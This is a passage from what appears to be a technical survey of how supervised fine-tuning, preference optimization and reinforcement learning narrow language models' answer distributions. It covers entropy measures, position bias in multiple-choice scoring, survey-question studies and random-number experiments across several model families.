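| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 8.69 | 3.92 | 4.77 |
| | SFT | 5.62 | 2.93 | 2.69 |
| | DPO | 5.75 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| | RL | 5.92 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

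An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally likely answers, and 1.09 bits to about two. SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in entropy in the larger OLMo model and 73% in the smaller one. In Tülu 3, entropy fell by one bit at SFT and then hardly changed. The OLMo models' divergence from other models also stayed almost constant after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the OLMo models' surprisal almost entirely by making their output more repetitive.

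The true change in entropy from base to SFT could be larger or smaller than measured. Entropy measured from twenty samples can't exceed $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, so the Tülu base model, at 3.92, is probably more varied than it appears. But Parikh sampled the base models as raw text completions, and some of what they wrote wasn't an attempt to answer, so part of the change comes from the model learning to answer at all.

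Parikh read probabilities directly from the logits to separate preference from instruction following. For each category, Parikh compared about six candidates, the most common answers among the 105 models. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure stayed at 68% after SFT, but the most common answer's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%.

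This looks more like rescaling than reordering, at least among the candidates. But categories could have switched in opposite directions without changing the percentage, and the shortlist leaves out any unusual answers to which the base model gave high probability. Among sampled answers, the share that matched the most common answer rose further, from 23% to 54%. Much of SFT's effect was apparently to take probability away from words outside the shortlist.

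At least one common answer seems to have emerged during SFT. When asked to "pick a word", the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave that answer in 199 valid responses, which puts its probability below about 1.5%. It was the top answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Rescaling the base model's probabilities can't alone have made it the top answer, although the prompt format also differed between the base and SFT checkpoints. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. It was also the most frequent output of a synthetic random-word tool in that data, but whether this was the cause is unclear.

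Further training does not always narrow a model's answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. Version 3.2 comes from the same pretraining run but had more training and a new reinforcement learning recipe.

### How training data changes the picture

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the three post-training routes of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models: Think (for reasoning), Instruct (for conversation) and RL-Zero (RLVR alone). They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including math, code, summaries and stories. After removing any reasoning traces, they converted each output into an embedding, a vector meant to capture its meaning, and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between vectors. This distance is close to zero when all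 the outputs mean the same thing, though it is a different measure from answer entropy.

The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT. In Instruct, DPO removed far more diversity than it did in Think. Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model, and it raised diversity from 38% of the base model's to 62%. Comparing Instruct's SFT checkpoint with the base model misleadingly makes SFT appear to cause Instruct's largest loss.

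So how much SFT narrows a model's outputs depends on the demonstrations. Think's 2.3 million examples came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think the similar responses of the two teacher models explain the steep drop in Think. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether they contain reasoning traces, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

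RL-Zero's 93% diversity figure may reflect how little reinforcement learning changed the models. Its variants solved 50–61% of the GSM8K math problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

A model that learns to answer correctly will lose diversity on any question with one right answer, because it makes fewer different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss came from this by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, and on math problems 57–64% did. On two programming benchmarks, 38% remained for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, where most of the lost variety was in wrong programs. Even there, Think's correct solutions had rather similar program structures.

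The Think models did not regain the lost diversity when they answered without reasoning first. Their accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks, but their outputs were about as uniform as before. By contrast, Parikh found that turning reasoning off in 25 models that can run with or without it raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so their answers became less conventional. Those were different models on a different task, and surprisal isn't a pure measure of diversity. Still, the result makes it too early to conclude that written reasoning never narrows a model's answers.

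### Injecting metaphors

If SFT makes a model converge on certain answers, it may have taught the model those answers or only exposed preferences from pretraining. To test this, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from the LIMA dataset plus 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the metaphors were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The fine-tuned model still clearly favored one vehicle for each of four test topics, such as a river for time.

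Next they added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again from the base checkpoint. The results depended on how common the vehicle had been in the first experiment:

| Injected vehicle | Share of 100 sampled metaphors |
|---|---|
| The most common one | 48–92%, depending on the topic |
| The sixth most common | 1–12% |
| An implausible food | None took hold |

After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors.

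Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second claim, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times, and seven examples are still less than 1% of the training set. A safer conclusion is that SFT needs very little data to reinforce a metaphor the model already favors and more repetition to establish a new one. Fortier and colleagues also ranked the "existing" vehicles after a round of SFT, so the ranking may not exactly match the base model's.

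Prompting base models provides more direct evidence that these preferences exist before fine-tuning, because a few assistant-like words reproduced much of SFT's effect. When the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model compared time to a variety of things. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it chose a river in 87% of its metaphors. With the same opening, the OLMo 3 base model chose a thief in 85%.

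However, the base model's favorite wasn't always the favorite after the study's SFT or in Meta's own assistant. Giving the base model example metaphors about nature also shifted its choices toward nature. A base model seems to have several sets of favorites, and both prompts and training data influence which set appears.

### Random numbers and the base model's many distributions

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, examined these multiple distributions in OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 15 random-choice tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die. For each task and checkpoint, they started the reply in up to 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

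The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. One opening might produce a peak at 7 and another a peak at 1. After SFT, the opening made very little difference, and the answers nearly always followed the same distribution. Samanta and colleagues then looked for the base-model distribution closest to the SFT distributions and called it the seed. With $X_{\text{base}}$ and $X_{\text{SFT}}$ as the sets of distributions from the two checkpoints, and MSE as the mean squared difference between two distributions, they calculated

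$$r_d = \frac{\max_{x \in X_{\text{SFT}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}}, x)}{\max_{x \in X_{\text{base}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}}, x)}.$$

A low ratio means that every SFT distribution is much closer to the seed than the most distant base distribution is. The ratio dropped sharply at SFT. The researchers conclude that SFT selects a distribution that was already available in the base model.

Some of this closeness comes from the method. The seed is the best match among up to 100 candidates, and the denominator uses the worst match, so even a fairly loose resemblance would produce a low ratio. We can also identify the seed only after seeing the result of SFT, and Samanta and colleagues list predicting it in advance as an open problem. In their favor, a seed from OLMo 2's base model also matched the distribution Tülu 3 reached after SFT, even though Tülu 3 has a different base model.

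DPO and reinforcement learning then sharpened the distribution. Samanta and colleagues took the seed's most likely options, enough to cover 90% of its probability, and added up the probability each later checkpoint gave them. By the end of post-training, the total was about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. The exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500, where probability didn't concentrate on those options. An increase in this total shows that the later stages raised the probability of the same group of options, but not that the options kept their order within the group, as rescaling would require.

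These experiments make it hard to give a single figure for the entropy lost at SFT, because the base model's answer distribution depends on how it is prompted. A researcher may find a large drop after prompting the base model with plain text, but a small one after starting its reply in the style of an assistant. Changes after SFT are easier to measure because the SFT checkpoint and all later ones can handle the same chat format.

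### Token entropy in the Zephyr models

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured token entropy and the variety of complete responses on one chain of models: the Mistral-7B base model, an SFT version of it, and Zephyr-7B, which adds DPO. To measure token entropy, Liu had each model answer 200 TruthfulQA questions in up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. At each position, Liu normalized the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and computed their entropy, then averaged over the response.

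To measure how much responses varied, Liu sampled ten responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The entropy over these groups approximates answer entropy. Both measures are in nats.

| Stage | Token entropy | Entropy over response groups | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.175 | 2.170 | 0.0% |
| SFT | 1.055 | 2.024 | 1.5% |
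| DPO | 0.776 | 1.897 | 4.0% |

Keeping only ten tokens leaves out the tail of the distribution, which is probably largest in the base model, so the real fall in token entropy may be larger than measured. Each model also wrote its own text, so the averages were computed over different text as well as with different weights.

Under DPO, token entropy fell much more than group entropy on average, by 34% compared with 13%. The share of questions on which all ten responses fell into one group jumped, but only to 4%. Liu nevertheless describes these results as DPO collapsing response diversity while leaving 66% of token entropy in place.

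The response measure may understate the loss of variety, because ten samples can't have a group entropy above $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats and the base model was already at 2.17. Grouping by shared characters also treats differently worded versions of an answer as different answers. In a test on another model, all responses fell into one group for 40% of questions by this method and for 79% when Liu grouped them by embeddings.

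### Why token entropy and answer entropy can diverge

A response determines its own final answer. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty over whole responses therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t H_t\Bigr] = H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response} \mid \text{answer}),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ and the expectation is over responses sampled from the model. The last term is the variety among responses that reach the same answer by different wording or reasoning. In a long response, it usually dominates.

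Suppose a model writes 200 tokens with an average token entropy of 0.5 bits, or 100 bits in total. If it is equally likely to give each of four answers, the choice of answer accounts for 2 of those bits. If training then made the model always give the same answer and changed nothing else, average token entropy would fall from 0.50 to 0.49 bits. If training also added more than 2 bits of entropy to the reasoning, average token entropy would rise even though answer entropy fell to zero.

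Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that some models trained with RLVR had higher average token entropy than before training, but their final answers were more concentrated. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 Think's stories. A measure of word variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

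One-word answers like those in Parikh's census leave hardly any room for different wordings of the same answer, so token entropy at the answer is nearly the same as answer entropy.

### SFT or DPO?

Liu attributes the loss of diversity to DPO, while Parikh and Fortier et al. attribute it to SFT. Much of this disagreement disappears when we compare the same models. Liu and Parikh both tested Tülu 3 8B, and both found that SFT reduced variety and the later stages didn't reduce it much further. In Liu's study, entropy over response groups fell from 2.209 nats in the base model to 2.123 after SFT, then rose to 2.174 in the final model, a value not significantly different from the base model's.

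On the Zephyr chain, whether SFT or DPO reduces entropy more depends on the measure. Group entropy fell by about the same amount at each stage, 0.146 nats at SFT and 0.127 at DPO. Token entropy fell by 0.120 at SFT and 0.279 at DPO, so DPO accounts for 70% of that decline. The share of questions whose answers all fall into a single group also rose more at DPO, but it wouldn't change if SFT reduced the groups on a question from nine to three.

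Fortier and colleagues measured the similarity of responses instead. They sampled 50 responses from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints to each of 100 open-ended queries. The responses were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR increased the similarity only a little. The researchers left out base models because a fair prompt was hard to construct, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the similarity SFT added.

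The loss of diversity also varies between training recipes. Olmo 3 Think had little diversity left for DPO to remove, while Instruct had much more. Liu reports that Zephyr and Tülu 3 used the same KL strength in DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, yet only Zephyr became noticeably less diverse afterward, so preference data and other details must also matter. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses a different measure of diversity, based on how well a base model can predict one response given the others, and finds that diversity in OLMo 2 7B declined at every stage.

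In the OLMo and Tülu models, SFT seems to change the entropy of short answers more than any other stage, though some of that change comes from a difference in how the model interprets the prompt. DPO's contribution ranges from almost nothing to a substantial share, depending on its data and on how much variety remains after SFT. No one has yet varied the SFT data and the preference data independently in these comparisons, so we can't say how much each stage contributes in general.

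### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Token entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a rapid decline as a consistent finding for GRPO and similar algorithms. The size of the drop depends on the starting checkpoint. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO from two checkpoints. In the run from the base model, entropy started at about 2.0, fell sharply within 20 steps and settled below 0.10. In the run from an SFT checkpoint, it started at about 0.30, declined more slowly and ended higher than in the base-model run.

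So SFT had already removed most of the entropy that reinforcement learning would otherwise have removed. Each stage's share of the decline depends on what came before it, which is another reason to be careful about crediting a stage with a fixed share.

More SFT can make entropy fall more steeply during later reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model after one to almost six passes over the SFT data. Before reinforcement learning, entropy generally fell with more passes, from 0.249 nats after one to 0.120 after the most, with one exception. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then reduced it by 24% to 64%, and the lower the starting entropy, the larger the percentage drop. The best rate of solving a problem within ten attempts was 81% for the model with the least SFT and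 48% for the model with the most.

The change in entropy varies by token. According to *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), entropy falls most on tokens unrelated to the task early in RLVR. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that after RLVR on the Qwen3-14B base model, more than 86% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as before, and entropy tended to rise on the tokens where it had been highest.

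Reward design and response length also affect entropy. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model rewarded only for its answers soon wrote much shorter responses, and its token entropy dropped sharply. A model also rewarded for formatting kept longer responses and higher entropy, but the two models ended up about equally accurate. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) likewise found no stable relation between entropy curves and accuracy across six training objectives. In its experiments, token entropy was generally higher in failed responses than in successful ones, so average entropy can fall just because a model succeeds more often.

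*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured answer entropy directly by sampling 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models and grouping them by final answer. Answer entropy fell after RLVR at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated their responses on a wrong answer, which made correct answers even rarer.

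Lowering the temperature would have much the same effect. The losses show up when researchers draw enough samples to catch rare successes. Wu and colleagues compared one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR to its starting model, with a thousand or more attempts per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once.

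## How to read a near-uniform answer distribution in a base model

The flatter the base model's distribution, the more entropy post-training can appear to remove, but a flat distribution can have several causes. Suppose a base model is asked which of four rivers is longest and gives the Volga 26%, the Danube and the Rhine 25% each, and the Elbe 24%. If the base model has learned nothing about river lengths, an assistant that answers "Volga" with 93% confidence after post-training has either learned something or become overconfident. If the base model has learned the answer but not that it should reply with a letter, post-training may only have trained it to use the format.

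### Five explanations and their tests

A base model may spread its probability evenly because it lacks the information to choose. Or no option may be better than another, as when someone asks for a random number, and then an even spread is ideal. The model may not be following the answer format, so that the probabilities of the letters A to D have little to do with the question. It may strongly favor whichever option comes first, but shuffling the options and averaging the results hides this bias. Or it may consistently prefer one option by a tiny margin.

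| Explanation | Probability on valid answers | Distribution in any one option order | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | High | Flat | The right answer leads no more often than chance, whatever the format |
| Indifference | High | Flat | No option is better, and no option leads consistently |
| Format not taken up | Often low | Any shape | A preference appears after labeled examples, or when we score the answer text |
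| Position bias averaged away | Any | Peaked, with a peak that moves when the order changes | The model picks one letter far too often |
| Tiny consistent preference | High | Nearly flat | The same option keeps leading, or the right one leads far more often than chance |

Several of these explanations can be true of one model. It is hardest to establish that the model lacks the information, because a better prompt might still bring it out. If a probe can decode the right answer from the model's activations, the information is present even though the model's answers don't reflect it.

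### Format uncertainty and answer uncertainty

Before we interpret the shape of an answer distribution, we should check how much of the model's probability it covers. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to reply. If each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ belongs to exactly one format $F$, then

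$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}.$$

The format term is the total probability of all responses in a given format, such as those that start directly with a letter. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 4, 2, 1 and 1%. The format term is 8%, and the answer term for A is 4/8, or 50%. The raw 4% is a misleading measure of the model's confidence in A because it is low mostly due to the format term, and A is still twice as likely as any other letter.

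He et al. tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. When the prompt contained no labeled examples, the models gave the answer letters little total probability and were underconfident. With five labeled examples, that total rose and the models' confidence was well calibrated.

Changing the format from "A" to "(A)" had a similar effect. Few other replies begin with a parenthesis, whereas "A" might be the first word of a sentence, so the opening parenthesis settles the format before the model writes the letter. After the parenthesis, confidence with and without labeled examples differed much less.

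He et al. also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a toy multiple-choice task in which it had to pick the option containing a given word. In some runs they trained only the answer format, for instance by teaching the model to prefer "(A)" to "It's (A)". The model used the format more often, but its accuracy, confidence and calibration on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model given five examples. When they trained the choice of letter instead, the model became overconfident on MMLU, most severely with DPO. So a model can learn to reply with a letter without becoming more confident in its answers, at least when it is trained on the format alone.

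Their interpretation assumes that labeled examples change the format but barely affect the answer term. This seems reasonable for exam questions but less safe for random choices, where Samanta and colleagues found that the opening words of the reply could change which number a base model was most likely to choose.

### What probability on valid answers can show

Labeled examples are very effective at making a model choose one of the listed answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested six models, three of them base models. With lettered options and a single labeled example, all six put nearly 100% of their probability on the listed answers.

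A model can put most of its probability on the listed answers without using the question. On MMLU, the models put an average of 67% of their probability on those answers when the prompt showed the options but not the question. Adding the question to a prompt raised this total by only about 3 percentage points on average, though it raised accuracy by about 12 points.

Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options, even though the listed answers then received the least total probability. If we had tested these models only with lettered options, we would have seen high probability on the listed answers but poor accuracy, and might have concluded that the models lacked knowledge they could use. Low total probability on the listed answers is therefore a reason to distrust a flat distribution, but a high total doesn't establish that the model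 lacks the knowledge.

### Scoring the answer text

Researchers can avoid answer letters by appending each option to the question separately and measuring how probable its text is. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls this the cloze formulation and traces it to the evaluation of GPT-3, which performed much better this way. The order of the options can't affect the result because the model is given only one at a time, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. If a model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the letters but ranks the correct answers first when scored by their text, we can rule out missing information as the cause of the near-uniform distribution.

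Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared evaluation methods on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters. They judged each method by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Answer-text scoring won 76% of its comparisons with otherwise identical setups, and letter scoring won 20%. In three models with at least 7 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. Three models is a small sample, but the narrower gap is consistent with small base models not yet having learned the lettered format.

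Answer-text scores bring back the competition between different wordings of the same answer. To correct for it, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed comparing each option's probability with how likely its text was before the model saw the question:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{option}_i \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{option}_i \mid \text{general context}).$$

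Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that this competition between wordings can't change which option leads if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In a nearly flat distribution that gap may be one percentage point, so even 2% on unlisted wordings could hide which answer is most probable overall.

Scoring methods can also make a distribution look flat. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, and many researchers correct for this by dividing each log-probability by the number of characters. Suppose two 20-character options have log-probabilities of −20 and −26. The first is about 400 times as likely as the second, or 99.8% against 0.2%. After division, the scores are −1.0 and −1.3, which convert to 57% against 43%. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy now mostly reflects the division. Answer-text scores are better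 evidence of how a model ranks the options than of how much their probabilities differ.

### A position bias that averages to uniform

Shuffling the options and averaging the results is a standard way to remove position bias, but it can make a very confident model look completely undecided. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on the first option. We ask it a question with four rivers as the options, and rotate the list so that each river comes first once. The entropy is zero in each order, but averaging over the four rotations gives every river 25%. The entropy of that average is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, the maximum for four options.

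We can separate the two cases by splitting the entropy of the average. Let $p_o$ be the distribution over rivers in order $o$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over the four orders. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4} H(p_o) + I(\text{order};\,\text{answer}).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much we learn about the model's answer from the order of the options. The three models in this table look identical after averaging (all figures are in nats):

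| Model | Mean entropy within an order | Mutual information | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gives the first option 70%, the others 10% each | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Gives every option 25% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Real models can come close to the top row. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports that GPT-2 was almost always right when the correct answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. The study found a much weaker effect on accuracy in Mistral and SOLAR, and an insignificant one in the Llama models.

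Newer base models can still have a strong position bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave sets of survey questions about political and social opinions to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They numbered the options and took the number with the highest logit as the answer. All three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the model chose it every time.

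Liu and colleagues left these outputs out of their analysis because they judged that the base models had not yet learned to answer with an option number, so the outputs could not be interpreted as value preferences. This was sensible, since rotating the options and averaging would have made the models appear to hold almost perfectly balanced opinions. However, their counts don't measure how peaked the distributions were. A model that always favored the first of four options with 26% probability would have chosen it as consistently as one that gave it 99%.

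### Recovering a preference beneath the bias

A strong position bias can also hide a preference for one option's content. Suppose the logit of each option is the sum of a content score and a position score. The Volga has a content score of 1 and the other rivers 0, while the first position adds 5 and the others add nothing. When the Volga comes first, it gets 99.3% of the probability. In each of the other three rotations it gets 1.8%. Its average over the four rotations is 26%, close to the 25% it would get if the model had no preference.

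If we average the log-probabilities instead, every river picks up each position score exactly once:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4}\log p_o(i) = c_i + \text{constant},$$

where $c_i$ is the content score of river $i$. Exponentiating and normalizing gives the Volga 48%, which is what the model would have given it without any position bias. This recovery is exact only if the two scores simply add up, and real models probably don't behave so neatly.

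*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes PriDe, a method that likewise splits a prediction into a preference over contents and a prior over the labels A to D. PriDe estimates the prior by permuting the options on a small number of questions, then uses it to correct the model's answers to later ones. The paper also cites Hanna and Feng's finding that rotating the options often improves accuracy. When it does, the model must have had some information about the right answer that the position bias obscured.

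### Survey questions

Researchers have studied flat answer distributions most closely with survey questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. The researchers normalized the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer letters. To compare questions with different numbers of options, they divided each distribution's entropy by the maximum possible for that question, so that 1 means a uniform distribution.

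With the options in their original order, the entropy of the base models' answers increased with model size but hardly depended on the question. For example, people split almost evenly when asked their sex, and the great majority say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but the models' entropy was about the same for both questions.

All the models favored the letter A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer did so especially strongly. The researchers measured this bias as

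$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the probability of A averaged over option orders and $k$ is the number of options. The bias remained substantial even when they moved the label A to other positions in the list, so it belongs partly to the letter and not only to the position. Once they averaged the answers over many option orders, the base models' entropy was close to 1 for every question and every size of model.

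These results suggest different explanations for near-uniform answers in small and large base models. In the smallest models, entropy was low in the original order and close to its maximum after averaging over orders, so most of the averaged entropy must be mutual information between order and answer. In the largest models, entropy was already higher in the original order, so more of the flatness existed before averaging.

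Indifference doesn't explain the remaining flatness well, because "no" is a far better guess than "yes" on the question about giving birth. A model with tens of billions of parameters has also probably learned that most people didn't have a baby last year. My best guess is that the prompt format causes the flatness, though the pattern held under several other prompt styles.

Instruction-tuned models had a similar bias toward answer A, but after averaging, the entropy of their answers varied much more from question to question. Their answers were less uniform but not reliably closer to those of the US population. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, yet they were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

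Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used these findings to challenge earlier claims about whose opinions language models represent. A flat distribution is always closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided. A model can therefore appear to represent moderates, for example, only because moderates are split on many questions.

Other researchers have since confirmed that option order matters, including in post-trained models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved a small instruction-tuned model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) also found that order alone could greatly change an answer distribution and its entropy. Its simulated population of fine-tuned models split 48% to 52% on whether it should be legal to train AI on copyrighted material. On the questions that split the population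 most evenly, some individual models strongly favored one side, so averaging over models can hide strong preferences, as averaging over orders can.

Flat distributions don't behave like weak human opinions. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reworded and reordered survey questions in ways known to sway people, and sampled 50 answers per question from nine models. People with weak opinions are easier to sway, but the models were less likely to change their answers when their original distribution had high entropy. One possible explanation is that many of those distributions were flat because the model barely responded to the question's content, but the experiment didn't test that.

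### A preference too small to see in the entropy

Suppose a model answers two-option questions and gives the true option 0.52 and the false one 0.48 every time. Its entropy is 0.6923 nats, or 99.9% of the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.6931$. Yet the true option always leads, so accuracy is 100%, and every true option scores higher than every false one, so the AUC is 1. The log-odds of the true option are

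$$\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.080.$$

Lowering the temperature to 0.02 multiplies the logits by 50, which raises the difference between them to 4.00 and corresponds to a probability of 0.98. This would make a model that appears to be guessing both confident and accurate, without changing how it ranks the answers.

Another model could also have a confidence of 0.52 on every question, but with its leading option right only 52% of the time. The same rescaling would give it 98% confidence and leave its accuracy at 52%. The two models have identical entropy on every question, but a few questions are usually enough to distinguish them by how often they rank the right option first. A model that guesses at random has a chance of about one in a thousand of ranking the right option first on ten two-option questions in a row. Showing that an accuracy of 52% is better than chance takes far more data,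 because even with 2,500 questions the difference from 50% is only two standard errors.

The always-right model is also badly calibrated, because its confidence is 52% and its accuracy is 100%. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, pretraining should remove an error this easy to correct when the questions resemble the training data. Such an extreme case would therefore be surprising among direct answers in a familiar format. It is more plausible when the options are labeled with letters or numbers that the model hasn't learned to use. A weaker version, in which the right option gets the highest probability on most questions, is also more plausible.

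Researchers need to read the probabilities directly to detect preferences this small. With 50 samples per question and ties split evenly, the always-right model's majority answer would be the true option only about 61% of the time. Parikh's logit test in the One-Word Census found a larger preference of this kind. Base models that gave varied answers when sampled still ranked the most common answer first in over half of the categories.

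Rounding limits how small a preference we can measure. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) ran the same model weights on two machines that used different number formats. When the models always took the most likely token, the two machines agreed on the leading answer in 117 of 125 cases. They disagreed when the top two answers were nearly tied, because a tiny rounding difference was then enough to change which one led. A 0.52 to 0.48 lead could therefore be noise on a single question, but not if it favors the right answer on hundreds of them.

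Questions of opinion or taste have no right answer, but we can still check whether the model favors the same answer when we reword the question or reorder the options. It should if it has a small but real preference, whereas an indifferent model should have no stable favorite.

### When every answer is equally good

A request for a random number is a good test of indifference, because the ideal answer distribution is uniform. Ansari asked for a random integer from 1 to $N$ and calculated the probability of every possible answer. Adding up the ways $v$ of writing the integer $n$, with and without a leading space, gives

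$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v).$$

The stop term is needed because a model that writes "1" may be partway through writing "17". The valid mass is the sum of $P(n)$ over all $N$ integers, which is the probability that the model gives a bare integer in the range and then stops. Dividing each $P(n)$ by the valid mass gives the answer distribution.

Ansari measured each distribution's distance from uniform as the share of probability on the wrong integers:

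$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{P(n)}{\text{valid mass}} - \frac{1}{N}\right|.$$

For $N = 30$, the OLMo 2 7B base model had a distance from uniform of 0.063 and a valid mass of 0.995. Its most likely answer, 19, had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% in a uniform distribution. The Mistral-7B base model had a slightly smaller distance, 0.061, but a valid mass of only 0.027. OLMo almost always gave a valid number and spread its answers almost evenly. Mistral's distance describes only the 2.7% of the time that it gave a valid answer. Ansari excluded every case with a valid mass below 0.10.

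Post-trained models can fail this check too. Mistral-7B-Instruct often started with a suitable digit but almost never stopped after it, so its valid mass was below 0.0001.

The base models had some preference against the endpoints. In the median base model, 1 and 30 were each only about a third as likely as the average number in between. The same pattern appeared at all five ranges, from $N = 5$ to $N = 100$, so the preference is real, though it is hard to see in the overall entropy. Post-training all but eliminated the endpoints as answers. Sharpening alone could plausibly do this, since raising a ratio of 0.32 to the eighth power reduces it to about 0.0001.

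The median base model gave 10 and 20 slightly more than their uniform share, 1.12 times as much. After post-training, the figure was 0.06. Sharpening can't explain this drop, so post-training seems to have added the avoidance of round numbers.

### The favorites of post-trained models

Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, and all 15 became less uniform. The increase in distance from uniform ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma 3 4B, whose post-trained version answered 17 almost every time. Its base version had answered 17 slightly less often than a uniform distribution would. Changing the base model's temperature could not produce that result, because 17 wasn't its most likely answer.

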